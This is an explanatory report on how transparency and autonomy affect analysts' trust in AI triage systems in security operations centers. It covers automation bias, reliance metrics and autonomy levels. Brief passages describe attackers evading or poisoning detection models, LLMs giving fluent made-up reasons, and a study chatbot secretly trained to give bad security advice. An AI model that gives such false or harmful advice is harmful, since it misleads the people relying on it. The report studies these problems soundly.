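# How transparency and autonomy affect people's trust in AI systems used for security

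## What trust, transparency and autonomy mean

Security teams use AI systems to sort and investigate warnings about possible attacks, and sometimes to respond, for example by disconnecting an infected computer from the network. Team members must decide how much to depend on these systems. Psychologists and engineers studied that decision in work with autopilots, paper mills and ships long before AI reached security work, and most of the vocabulary comes from that research. This report examines two properties of a system, its transparency (how much it lets users see) and its autonomy (how much it does without asking them).

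An analyst works in a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. In an ordinary case, the analyst gets an alert that a program on an accountant's laptop tried to read stored passwords at 2:14 in the morning. Next to the alert, an AI system displays its verdict, "harmless". The queue is long, and the analyst has about a minute to either accept the verdict and close the alert or check the laptop's records. If they accept a wrong verdict, an intruder steals the passwords.

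### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

Trusting a system is different from relying on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behavior. An analyst who accepts the system's verdict and closes an alert without looking at it is relying on the system, whether or not they trust it.

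An older definition, from management research, puts trust one step closer to action. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Lee and See reconcile the two definitions with a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behavior if circumstances allow. Mayer and colleagues use "trust" for the intention, while Lee and See use it for the preceding attitude, which Wisniewski and colleagues equate with perceived trustworthiness in Mayer's model. The disagreement is therefore more about which stage to call trust than about the psychology involved.

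Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude is more useful for security work, because many things besides trust affect behavior. An analyst who doubts the system may still accept its verdict because a minute is too short to check it. Another may trust the system but check anyway because the laptop belongs to someone who can authorize payments. Mayer and colleagues similarly note that an employee can cooperate with a colleague they do not trust because there is no alternative. A log of accepted verdicts therefore records reliance, and researchers need other evidence, such as questionnaires, to measure trust.

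Trustworthiness belongs to the system, not to the user. Mayer and colleagues trace it to ability, benevolence and integrity, but they had in mind a party that people see as acting of its own will, which fits software badly. Lee and See use three counterparts:

- Performance is what the system does, including its record of right and wrong verdicts.
- Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
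- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that.

The analyst may have seen two hundred correct verdicts (performance) without knowing how the system reaches them or whether its designers intended it to detect password theft. Lee and See report that trust with a single basis tends to be volatile, while trust with several can be quite stable. An analyst who trusts the system only for its correct verdicts has little reason to keep trusting it once it makes a mistake.

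### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on the task. Overtrust is trust above that level, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is trust below it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call the corresponding behaviors misuse, which is relying on automation too much, and disuse, which is neglecting it. They also use the term abuse for when designers and managers automate a job without considering how this affects the people who still work in it.

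People have trusted automation both too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Security teams could plausibly make either error. *Navigating Autonomy* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2024), an interview study with security experts, cites earlier research in which specialists were especially averse to advice from algorithms.

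A trusting temperament differs from overtrust. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the evidence.

A user's overall level of trust can be right while the details are wrong. Lee and See use the term resolution for how finely trust tracks differences in capability. With poor resolution, a large change in the system's capability changes the user's trust only slightly. Functional specificity means having separate levels of trust for separate functions, so an analyst might accept verdicts on phishing emails but check those on stolen passwords. Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. The alert on the accountant's laptop calls for all three,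 because knowing whether the system is good overall isn't enough to decide whether to accept this verdict, on this kind of alert, tonight.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking the available evidence. It produces two types of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Closing the laptop alert because the system wrongly labelled it "harmless" has elements of both, since the analyst acts on a wrong output and misses an attack as a result.

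In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured two errors in a simulated flight task: missing events that an automated aid didn't announce, and following its recommendations when they were wrong. Eighty undergraduates kept a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them that the aid could fail but the instruments never did. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Participants with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while those without it missed 0.18. On another six occasions, the aid gave a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, and participants followed it 3.92 times on average. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times.

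The same participants estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was actually 94%, yet they still relied on it instead of looking for themselves. Estimated reliability is only one part of trust, so this does not rule out some other kind of overtrust. But it shows that people can underestimate a system's reliability and still stop checking it.

People with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. But their mistakes were concentrated where the aid failed. That trade-off is good for students in a simulator, but worse where someone is looking for those failures. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats automation bias as a significant challenge for national security and military uses of AI.

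### What an alert is worth

Deciding which alerts are real attacks and which can be closed is alert triage. A system that does it can fail in two ways. A false positive is a harmless event that the system labels an attack. A false negative is a real attack that it labels harmless. Two ratios describe how well it does:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{real attacks flagged}}{\text{all alerts flagged}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{real attacks flagged}}{\text{all real attacks}}$$

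Both matter to the analyst, and so does the base rate, the share of alerts that are real attacks. Suppose 1,000 alerts arrive in a day and 10 are real. The system catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags one in ten of the harmless alerts.

| | System flags an attack | System labels harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 9 | 1 (false negative) | 10 |
| Harmless event | 99 (false positives) | 891 | 990 |
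| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Recall is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Precision is 9 out of 108, about 8%, so eleven of every twelve warnings are false. The verdict "harmless" is right 891 times out of 892, so it deserves much more trust than a warning does. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference. The system is right on 90% of alerts, but a useless program that labeled every alert harmless would be right on 99%.

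Checking is also hard to keep up when mistakes are this rare. An analyst who re-examined every "harmless" verdict would make 892 checks to find one mistake. It would be understandable to give up after hundreds of checks that found nothing, but that one missed attack is a tenth of the day's total.

During a large intrusion, the base rate might rise so that 100 of the 1,000 alerts are real. With the same recall and the same rate of false positives, the system flags 90 real attacks and 90 harmless events, so precision rises to 50%. It also misses 10 attacks among 820 "harmless" verdicts. That verdict is now wrong about eleven times as often as before, although the software hasn't changed. An analyst whose trust in "harmless" verdicts was well calibrated on a quiet day therefore trusts them too much during the intrusion, when that trust matters most.

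Parasuraman and Riley blame false alarms for much of the disuse of automation, and they trace many of these alarms to designers who ignored the base rate when trading off false alarms against misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on aviation warnings, points out that when hazards are rare, a designer who wants few misses must accept more false alarms. Operators then start to ignore the warnings, which is known as the "cry-wolf" effect. The paper also cites a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, in which a person with an alarm could outperform the person alone only if the false alarm rate was fairly low.

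### What is special about security

Real attacks are rare only as a share of everything that sets off an alert, and the arithmetic above depends on that share. Attempted attacks are common. Roch and colleagues cite an average of 1,248 a week per organization.

Security analysts make one-minute decisions two hundred times a shift. Their time is short partly because an intruder keeps moving while they read and because there are too few analysts. Roch and colleagues cite an estimated worldwide shortage of 3.4 million security workers in 2022 and reports of chronic overload among existing staff.

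In security, both acting and waiting can have effects that cannot be undone. A technician can reconnect an isolated laptop in minutes, but wiping a server may destroy the only evidence of how the intruder got in, and isolating the wrong machine in a hospital could interrupt care. During a delay, a thief may copy a customer database, and nobody can recall it afterwards. A rule such as "when in doubt, wait for a human" can therefore cause harm in security, unlike in settings where stopping is always the safe choice.

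The largest difference between AI used for security and cockpit instruments is that attackers try to fool the AI. An attacker can try variations of an attack until the system labels one harmless, then use that one everywhere. Attackers can also tamper with the data a model learns from, which Roch and colleagues list among the new risks of AI in security. A system that caught 90% of last year's attacks may therefore catch a smaller share of next month's, and a long run of correct verdicts is weaker evidence of reliability than it would be in aviation.

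### Four kinds of transparency

Transparency is what a system shows its users about its reasons, its uncertainty, its actions and how it was built. These four kinds of information help analysts in different ways and go wrong in different ways, though people often talk about transparency as a single quantity.

The screen might also give a reason for the output, such as "The program is the company's password manager, with a valid signature." The analyst can check that claim in seconds. But a stated reason can be false. Roch and colleagues note that large language models sometimes make up well-formed answers. A fluent false reason may be more persuasive than a verdict given without one.

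A system can state its uncertainty by showing a verdict such as "harmless, 70%". This helps if verdicts with that label are right about 70% of the time. If they are right only half the time, the precise-looking number can lead people to trust them too much.

*A record of actions.* An AI agent, a system that acts in software or on a network rather than only giving advice, can list the records it searched, the alerts it closed and the settings it changed. From this list, the analyst could notice that the system never examined the laptop's network traffic. But the list has to be short enough to read, and it does not explain why the system acted as it did.

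*Facts about the model and its data* include who built the model, what data they trained it on and how it scored on which tests. If the training data contained no attacks on accounting software, an analyst has reason to doubt the model's verdicts on that software before any alert arrives. These facts are the same for every alert, so they can help the analyst decide how much to trust the model at first, but they cannot show whether a particular verdict is right.

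These kinds of information correspond loosely to Lee and See's three bases of trust: performance, process and purpose. People learn mostly about process from reasons, mostly about performance from uncertainty and records, and about all three from facts about the model.

### How autonomy came to be graded

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known scale of automation in 1978, for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave it the ten-level form below in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Ten levels are more than most security teams can use, but five are enough to keep the distinctions that change what an analyst does.

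| Level | What the computer does | Step in security work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the human decides and acts | (no automation) |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Decision support |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Decision support |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Decision support |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves | Human approval |
| 6 | Allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts | Human veto |
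| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | Execute and inform |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | Full automation |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it selects the event for a report | Full automation |
| 10 | Decides and acts, and ignores the human | Full automation |

Suppose the system judges that the accountant's laptop is infected after all. With decision support, it recommends isolating the laptop, and the analyst does so. Under human approval, it isolates the laptop when the analyst clicks "yes". Under human veto, it isolates the laptop after, say, two minutes unless the analyst clicks "no". Under execute and inform, it isolates the laptop and then tells the analyst. Under full automation, it isolates the laptop without having to tell the analyst, who may first hear of it from the accountant. Moving from approval to veto is a small change, but it means that the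 laptop is isolated rather than left online when the analyst is too busy to respond.

Parasuraman and colleagues also saw that a single level of automation could not describe a whole system. They divided the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A typical SOC tool might collect records and rank alerts by itself, then suggest a response and wait for a person to approve it. A vendor who calls that tool "autonomous" and a critic who calls it "just decision support" could both be right, but about different stages.

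Other industries define levels of autonomy differently. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) collects several competing schemes for ships alone. One, from the certification agency Bureau Veritas, specifies who is responsible at each of the four stages for each degree of automation. In the top two degrees, the system does everything, and the only difference is whether it keeps the human informed. Levels 7 to 10 of the older scale differ in much the same way. The upper end of an autonomy scale is therefore largely a scale of transparency, and an experiment that compares "execute and inform" with full automation changes both at once. If users' trust changes, that comparison alone can't show whether autonomy or transparency was the cause.

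### What more autonomy leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the central difficulty of automating work. Designers automate the parts of a job that they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Watching is exhausting, and stepping in takes skill that the operator no longer practices because the machine does the routine work. The operator of a highly automated plant therefore needs more training than before, to prepare for rare but crucial interventions.

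Someone who has only been monitoring an automated system is slower to notice a failure, understands the situation less well and struggles to take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In a SOC, it could develop over years. Junior analysts learn what normal activity looks like by closing hundreds of dull alerts. If an AI system closes those alerts, analysts lose some of the practice that prepares them for the hard cases the team still has to handle.

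### What to expect when the design changes

Transparency could plausibly affect trust in three ways. It may raise trust, and Roch and colleagues cite research in which showing an AI system's reasoning increased the part of trust based on how competent the system seems. It may lower trust when a user sees a confidence score of only 60% or a reason that makes no sense. Or it may make trust more accurate, so that users trust the system more when its output is right and less when it is wrong.

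The goal is for people's trust to match the system's reliability, and average trust doesn't measure this. Suppose explanations lead analysts to accept 95% of correct verdicts, up from 85%, and 60% of wrong ones, up from 40%. Trust has risen, but the analysts have become worse at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. A fall in trust is an improvement if people previously trusted the system more than its reliability justified.

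When a system goes from needing people's approval to letting them veto its actions, or from a veto to notifying them afterward, they may check it less closely even if they trust it as much as before. The students in Skitka's study are a warning of this kind, since they rated the aid below its true reliability and still missed what it missed. A team that asked its analysts each month how much they trusted the system could see no change in their answers even as they stopped checking its work.

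## Measuring trust and overtrust

Questionnaires are a quick way to measure how much people trust a system. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that counted 30 separate scales but found that researchers most often wrote their own questions. Many of these homemade measures had only a single item. This makes results hard to compare between studies. A security team that wants to compare this year's answers with last year's is better off using an established scale.

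### Asking people

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system". Researchers subtract each negative rating from 8, so that a higher number always means more trust, and then average all 12. A security analyst who gives every negative statement a 2 and every positive one a 5 scores 5.4.

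The scale does pick up large differences between systems. McGrath and colleagues had 270 US adults read about a self-driving car, a shopping assistant for phone plans or a medical diagnosis app. Half read that the system had worked well, and the other half read that it had worked badly. Average trust in the shopping assistant was 5.03 among those who read that it had worked well and 3.38 among those who read that it had worked badly. The other two systems showed similar gaps.

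Jian and colleagues' trust scale is popular, but its construction has weaknesses. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's HRI Scale Database (2025) point out that Jian and colleagues tested single words but published full statements, without reporting how they turned the words into statements. It is unclear whether they tested the statements. They also treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, whereas McGrath and colleagues found that the negative and positive statements form two related groups. That could mean that distrust is partly separate from trust, or only that people answer negatively worded statements differently. The item "I am familiar with the system" also has little to do with the other 11.

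The statement "The system provides security" raises a further problem for security teams. An analyst might agree that an intrusion detector provides security because that is its purpose, whether or not they trust it.

Madsen and Gregor's Human-Computer Trust scale, also from 2000, is longer, with 25 items that respondents rate on a 12-point scale. The items fall into five groups: perceived reliability, perceived technical competence, perceived understandability, faith and personal attachment. The faith items, which concern believing the system's advice without knowing that it is right, are the closest of any here to a direct question about overtrust. Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, a short guide to the scale, describes the emotional items as the strongest indicators of trust but notes that nobody had reported a full validation. The five groups can help a team find out why trust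 is low, because an analyst who rates a system as competent but hard to understand needs something different from one who thinks it is wrong too often.

Neither questionnaire suits a busy shift, so McGrath and colleagues cut the Jian scale down to three statements:

- I am confident in the AI assistant.
- The AI assistant is reliable.
- I can trust the AI assistant.

The score is again the average, from 1 to 7. In a test with 182 people, the short form separated a good assistant from a bad one at least as well as the full scale did (5.22 against 2.66 on the short form, 5.05 against 3.45 on the full scale). The short form has no statement about the system's honesty or intent, an omission that matters in security because an attacker may have tampered with the system. In another test, however, scores on the short form fell when the assistant favored companies that had paid for a better ranking.

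All of these tests used written scenarios, and trust scores predicted what people said they intended to do. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that intentions and behavior can differ.

### Why a high score does not reveal overtrust

A questionnaire measures people's trust in a system but not the system's reliability, so it cannot show whether the two match. Suppose two teams both average 5.5 out of 7, but one team's system misses 1% of attacks and the other's misses 30%. The second team may well be overtrusting its system, but its score cannot show this because no one has worked out what level of reliability would justify a 5.5.

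People's ratings of a system can also change while the system stays the same. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people review the output of a simulated program that located objects in images. Those who corrected the boxes the program drew around objects trusted it less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Everyone thought the program was getting worse over time, although its accuracy was constant. In similar experiments with a program that sorted texts by topic, also with constant accuracy, participants thought it was getting better.

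One remedy is to ask analysts for estimates that the team can check, such as "Of 1,000 alerts that the system labels harmless, how many do you think are real attacks?" An analyst who answers one when the true rate is one in 80 is overestimating the system's reliability. The team should ask about "harmless" and "attack" verdicts separately. But even a low estimate of reliability doesn't rule out over-reliance, as Skitka's flight simulation showed.

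### Watching what people do

Reliance can be measured from people's behavior. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, and two simple measures each appeared in eight of them. The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the system's advice. The switching rate is the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. A SOC can also log how often analysts reject the system's verdicts (the override rate) and how long they spend checking them.

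Behavioral measures capture information that questionnaires miss. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behavior.

Raw agreement is a misleading measure of reliance when the system is usually right. For example, a system might be right on 95% of alerts, and an analyst who never looks at its verdicts might be right on 90%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 85.5% of alerts and both wrong on 0.5%, so they will agree on 86% even though the analyst doesn't rely on the system at all. A perfect analyst would agree with this system on 95% of alerts, only five percentage points below the 100% agreement of an analyst who approved every verdict unread.

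Override rates have the same weakness, since a person may be right or wrong to override the system. Checking time is also ambiguous, because ten seconds may be enough for a familiar false alarm but far too short for a stolen password. What people read in that time matters too. The same 2026 study found that people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less, while people who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. A log should therefore distinguish between opening the laptop's records and reading the system's account of them.

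### Relying on the right advice

A team wants to know whether people follow the AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure this by having each person decide twice, before and after seeing the advice. They then look only at cases where the person's first decision differed from the AI's advice.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right:

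$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the user switches to the correct advice}}{\text{cases in which the user is first wrong and the AI is right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the reverse:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the user keeps the correct judgment}}{\text{cases in which the user is first right and the AI is wrong}}$$

RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1, where 1 is ideal. A low RAIR indicates under-reliance on the AI, and a low RSR indicates over-reliance on it.

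Suppose two analysts, Ines and Omar, are tested on the same 100 alerts. Before seeing the system's advice, they make identical judgments, and each is right on 72 alerts. The system is right on 80.

| First judgment | System's verdict | Alerts | Ines ends up right | Omar ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 3 | 7 |
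| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 78 | 86 |

Ines and Omar score the same on every simple measure. Each switches 24 times and ends up agreeing with the system on 92 alerts and overriding it on 8. But Ines has an RAIR of 75% (15 out of 20) and an RSR of 25% (3 out of 12), while Omar has an RAIR of 95% and an RSR of 58%. Three of Ines's eight overrides were correct, compared with seven of Omar's.

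Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate overall when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Omar meets this standard, with 86 right against the system's 80. Ines does not, because although she improved on the 72 she got right alone, the system would have done better deciding every alert itself.

One reasonable objection to these measures is that they leave out the eight alerts on which both the analyst and the system were wrong. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases of initial agreement because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. In security, though, some of these cases are attacks that both missed, and the system's agreement may have discouraged the analyst from looking again. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less.

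An older approach is to count all the wrong advice a person ends up accepting. By that count, Ines over-relied on 17 of 20 wrong verdicts (85%), compared with 9 of 12 (75%) by the method of Schemmer and colleagues. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each approach, so two papers that report "over-reliance" may have measured different things.

Asking for a first judgment may also change the behavior being measured. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they accept advice, among the methods that improved appropriate reliance. An analyst who must commit to an answer first will probably examine the alert more closely than usual, so the test is likely to make analysts' reliance look somewhat more appropriate than it is in normal work.

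Small samples are a more practical problem. Ines's RSR is based on 12 alerts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 53%. Omar's runs from about 32% to 81%. The intervals overlap, so 100 alerts are not enough to be confident that Omar resists wrong advice better than Ines does.

### Better judgment or more willingness to accept

A person can accept more correct advice by becoming more discerning, or simply by accepting more advice. Signal detection theory, which researchers first developed for tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, separates the two. Let *H* be the share of correct advice that a person accepts and *F* the share of wrong advice that they accept. Then

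$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(75%) is 0.67 and *z*(95%) is 1.64. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the person tells correct advice from wrong advice, and is zero if they can't. Bias, *c*, is their general leaning, negative if they tend to accept advice and positive if they tend to reject it. Leaning toward acceptance makes sense when the advice is usually right, so "bias" here is not a criticism.

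On alerts where the person and the system initially disagree, *H* equals RAIR and *F* equals one minus RSR. Ines switched to the system's advice 75% of the time whether it was correct or wrong, so her sensitivity is zero.

| Measure | Ines | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 92% | 92% |
| Override rate | 8% | 8% |
| Switching rate | 24% | 24% |
| RAIR | 75% | 95% |
| RSR | 25% | 58% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*), disagreements only | 0 | 1.86 |
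| Bias (*c*), disagreements only | −0.67 | −0.72 |
| Final accuracy | 78% | 86% |

Omar is about as willing as Ines to take the system's advice, but he is much better at judging when to take it. If the calculation had covered all 100 alerts, Ines would have scored 0.50 for sensitivity, because her first judgments matched the system's more often when the system was right. A reported *d′* is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cases were used to calculate it.

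In the earlier example, explanations raised acceptance of correct verdicts from 85% to 95% and of wrong ones from 40% to 60%. By the same arithmetic, *d′* hardly changes (1.29 to 1.39), while *c* falls from −0.39 to −0.95, so the explanations mostly made people readier to accept any verdict. The gap between the two acceptance rates shrinks from 45 points to 35, but this doesn't mean people's judgment got worse. Whether their greater readiness to accept verdicts is harmful depends on how often the system is wrong and how serious each kind of mistake is.

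Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Each person saw 16 reviews with AI advice that was right on half of them, and some also saw the words that had most influenced the AI. Without these explanations, people switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time (RAIR) and kept their own correct answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time (RSR). Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. That is doubtful, because people switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to correct advice. They seem to have usually kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong.

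With explanations, RAIR rose to 38.9%, while RSR fell to 69.5%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. People switched to correct advice about eight percentage points more often than to wrong advice, a modest sign of better judgment. Average trust on a seven-point questionnaire barely changed (4.45 without explanations, 4.40 with them), so a team that measured only trust would have concluded that the explanations had no effect.

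Other studies show why a team needs both halves of the measure. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR, compared with explanations that only listed the features the AI had used. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations improved the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on whether people accepted advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. According to the paper, the improvement should not be taken to mean that explanations helped people distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice.

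### When attitudes and behavior come apart

Little of this research involves people who do security work. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review tested novices, and the 9,000 adults in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) were members of the public. Two smaller experiments did use security tasks, and in both, participants' self-reports poorly predicted their behavior.

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) told 15 people, none of them security professionals, that they were trying out a new cybersecurity chatbot. Each participant had to set up a work laptop in five tasks: choosing a password, configuring a firewall, installing antivirus software, deciding whether to encrypt the drive and setting the screen lock. For the last two tasks, the researchers secretly swapped in a chatbot they had trained to give bad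 advice, such as using a password of three or four characters or turning off the screen lock. The order of the tasks varied, so some participants did each task with the original chatbot and others did it with the bad one.

After every task, participants rated how trustworthy the instructions were. Among the tasks they classified, the researchers counted participants as trusting the good chatbot in 34 of 42 and the bad one in 11 of 28. By this measure, people noticed that something was wrong, but they still followed the bad chatbot's instructions in 16 of 30 tasks. One participant, who knew nothing about firewalls, followed the instructions while having "little confidence in their correctness". Another complained that the chatbot gave no good reason for its password advice, then chose a password made from the names of a person and a pet.

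The trust ratings were also affected by things other than the quality of the advice. Participants trusted the chatbot more when it gave correct directions through the Windows menus and less when it didn't. One participant distrusted the bad firewall advice only because they had tried to apply it in the wrong program. An attacker who kept the directions accurate could presumably keep trust high while giving harmful advice.

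The exact numbers are uncertain. The paper also reports that eight participants followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it, which would come to at least 20 tasks, not 16. The researchers relied partly on participants' actions to decide whether a middling trust rating counted as trust, which would tend to make attitudes and behavior look more consistent than they were. Participants also had no internet access and were told to act on the chatbot's advice, so some may have complied because they thought that was the job. This makes the study weaker evidence of how often employees would follow bad advice, but it doesn't weaken the main point, because analysts also follow tools they doubt when they have no alternative.

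A Dutch experiment found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) gave 57 master's students eight reports each from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and asked them to judge how likely attackers were to exploit a software flaw. Each report came with a recommendation of "medium" or "high", which the researchers attributed either to a senior human analyst or to an established machine learning algorithm. In half of the cases, they reversed the center's real assessment to make the recommendation wrong.

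The AI label nearly doubled the odds that a student would disagree with a recommendation, but students did not rate the AI's recommendations as more biased than the human's. The ratings differed by 0.005 points on a five-point scale, and an equivalence test supported treating them as equivalent.

Students who disagreed with a recommendation rated it 0.58 points more biased, whoever it supposedly came from. Whether the recommendation was actually wrong made no detectable difference to these ratings. The study can't show whether disagreement led students to see bias or the reverse. Either way, a team that asks its analysts whether a tool is biased may mostly be measuring how often they disagree with it.

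The students also did not distinguish well between right and wrong recommendations. Reversing the recommendation raised disagreement slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance. Students with some security experience had about half the odds of disagreeing as those with none, and van Gerwen and colleagues found no sign that this depended on whether the recommendation was right. In signal detection terms, experience seems to have changed the students' bias but not their sensitivity. These were students who had only a label to go on, with no record of either source's past performance, so professionals might well behave differently.

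### What to collect

The measures answer different questions, and a team should choose them by what it needs to decide.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Has people's attitude to the system changed? | The three-item trust scale, repeated over time |
| Why do they trust it or not? | The five parts of the Human-Computer Trust scale |
| Do they think it is more reliable than it is? | Their estimate of its error rate, compared with the real one |
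| How often do they do what it advises? | Agreement and override rates |
| Do they check? | How often they open the underlying records, and for how long |
| Do they change their minds at the right times? | RAIR and RSR together |
| Are they more discerning, or just more willing to accept? | Sensitivity and bias |
| Is the team better than the person or the system alone? | Final accuracy, compared with both |

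For a sample of alerts, a team should record the analyst's first judgment, the system's verdict, the final decision, whether and for how long the analyst had the underlying records open, and what the alert turned out to be. These five items are enough to calculate every measure in the lower half of the table. To measure attitudes, the team can add the three-item scale and one question about the error rate, perhaps once a month, which takes each person about a minute. If analysts have no time to record a first judgment, the team can still calculate how much correct and wrong advice they accept, but not RAIR or RSR.

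The sample has to include wrong verdicts, and a sample of ordinary work may contain none. If one "harmless" verdict in 892 is wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain no mistakes about nine times in ten. Schemmer and colleagues dealt with this by choosing reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, although it was right 86% of the time overall. A security team can do something similar with old cases or planted errors, as long as it doesn't treat the resulting agreement rate as the rate for ordinary work.

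Someone also has to establish what each alert really was without relying on the system's verdict or the analyst's decision. Using the label on the closed ticket, as many teams will be tempted to do, can hide overtrust. When an analyst accepts a wrong "harmless" verdict, the ticket is also labeled "harmless", and the mistake is recorded as a success.

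## Deciding how much the system may do on its own

Once a team has measured how often its system is right, it can decide what the system may do without human approval. To study how security professionals would make that decision, Roch and colleagues interviewed 27 people from 23 organizations between November 2023 and January 2024. The interviewees, who had worked in security for 15 years on average, said which of the five levels, from decision support to full automation, would suit each of their own tasks. The researchers combined the answers into a framework for choosing a level.

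### How security managers say they decide

The framework starts with the task. Interviewees asked whether AI or a person was better suited to it, and how urgent it was. They were happy to give AI repetitive, data-heavy work, such as searching logs around the clock, but wanted to keep work that depends on knowing the organization, such as weighing business risks or talking to customers in a crisis. Urgency was a reason to give AI more autonomy. One security architect pointed out that ransomware sometimes breaks out less than an hour after the first infection, so a response that waits for a person may come too late.

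The other starting point is trust, which interviewees based on their experience with the system, how well they could understand its results and whether a person could oversee it. Most said they trusted AI, often with conditions, but seven said they did not. One of the seven, the architect who had stressed speed, had "relatively little trust in systems that act autonomously". A person can thus see an urgent need for autonomy and still distrust it, and the framework has no formula for resolving that conflict.

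Task and trust then feed into a comparison of risk and benefit. The benefit is whatever AI adds over having a person do the job. The risk has three parts:

- how likely a mistake is, bearing in mind that people make them too
- how far the damage could spread, from one workstation to a company-wide shutdown
- whether anyone can undo the action

When an attack would be expensive and the response was easy to reverse, interviewees preferred a system that acted too soon to one that delayed. They were more reluctant to let the system act on its own when the result would be permanent, or when the system protected a hospital or critical infrastructure.

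The table gives the reasons and some of the tasks for each level.

| Level | When interviewees preferred it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | The task needs context, creativity or personal responsibility | Assessing risks, drafting policies |
| Human approval | AI is suited to the task, time is not critical, consequences could be far-reaching | Patching software, isolating infected machines after an incident |
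| Human veto | Consequences are far-reaching and hard to reverse | Managing storage |
| Execute and inform | Time is critical, someone can reverse or limit the consequences | Configuring firewalls, analyzing logs, detecting phishing emails |
| Full automation | The task is routine and the consequences are minimal | Assigning and checking user privileges, detecting malware |

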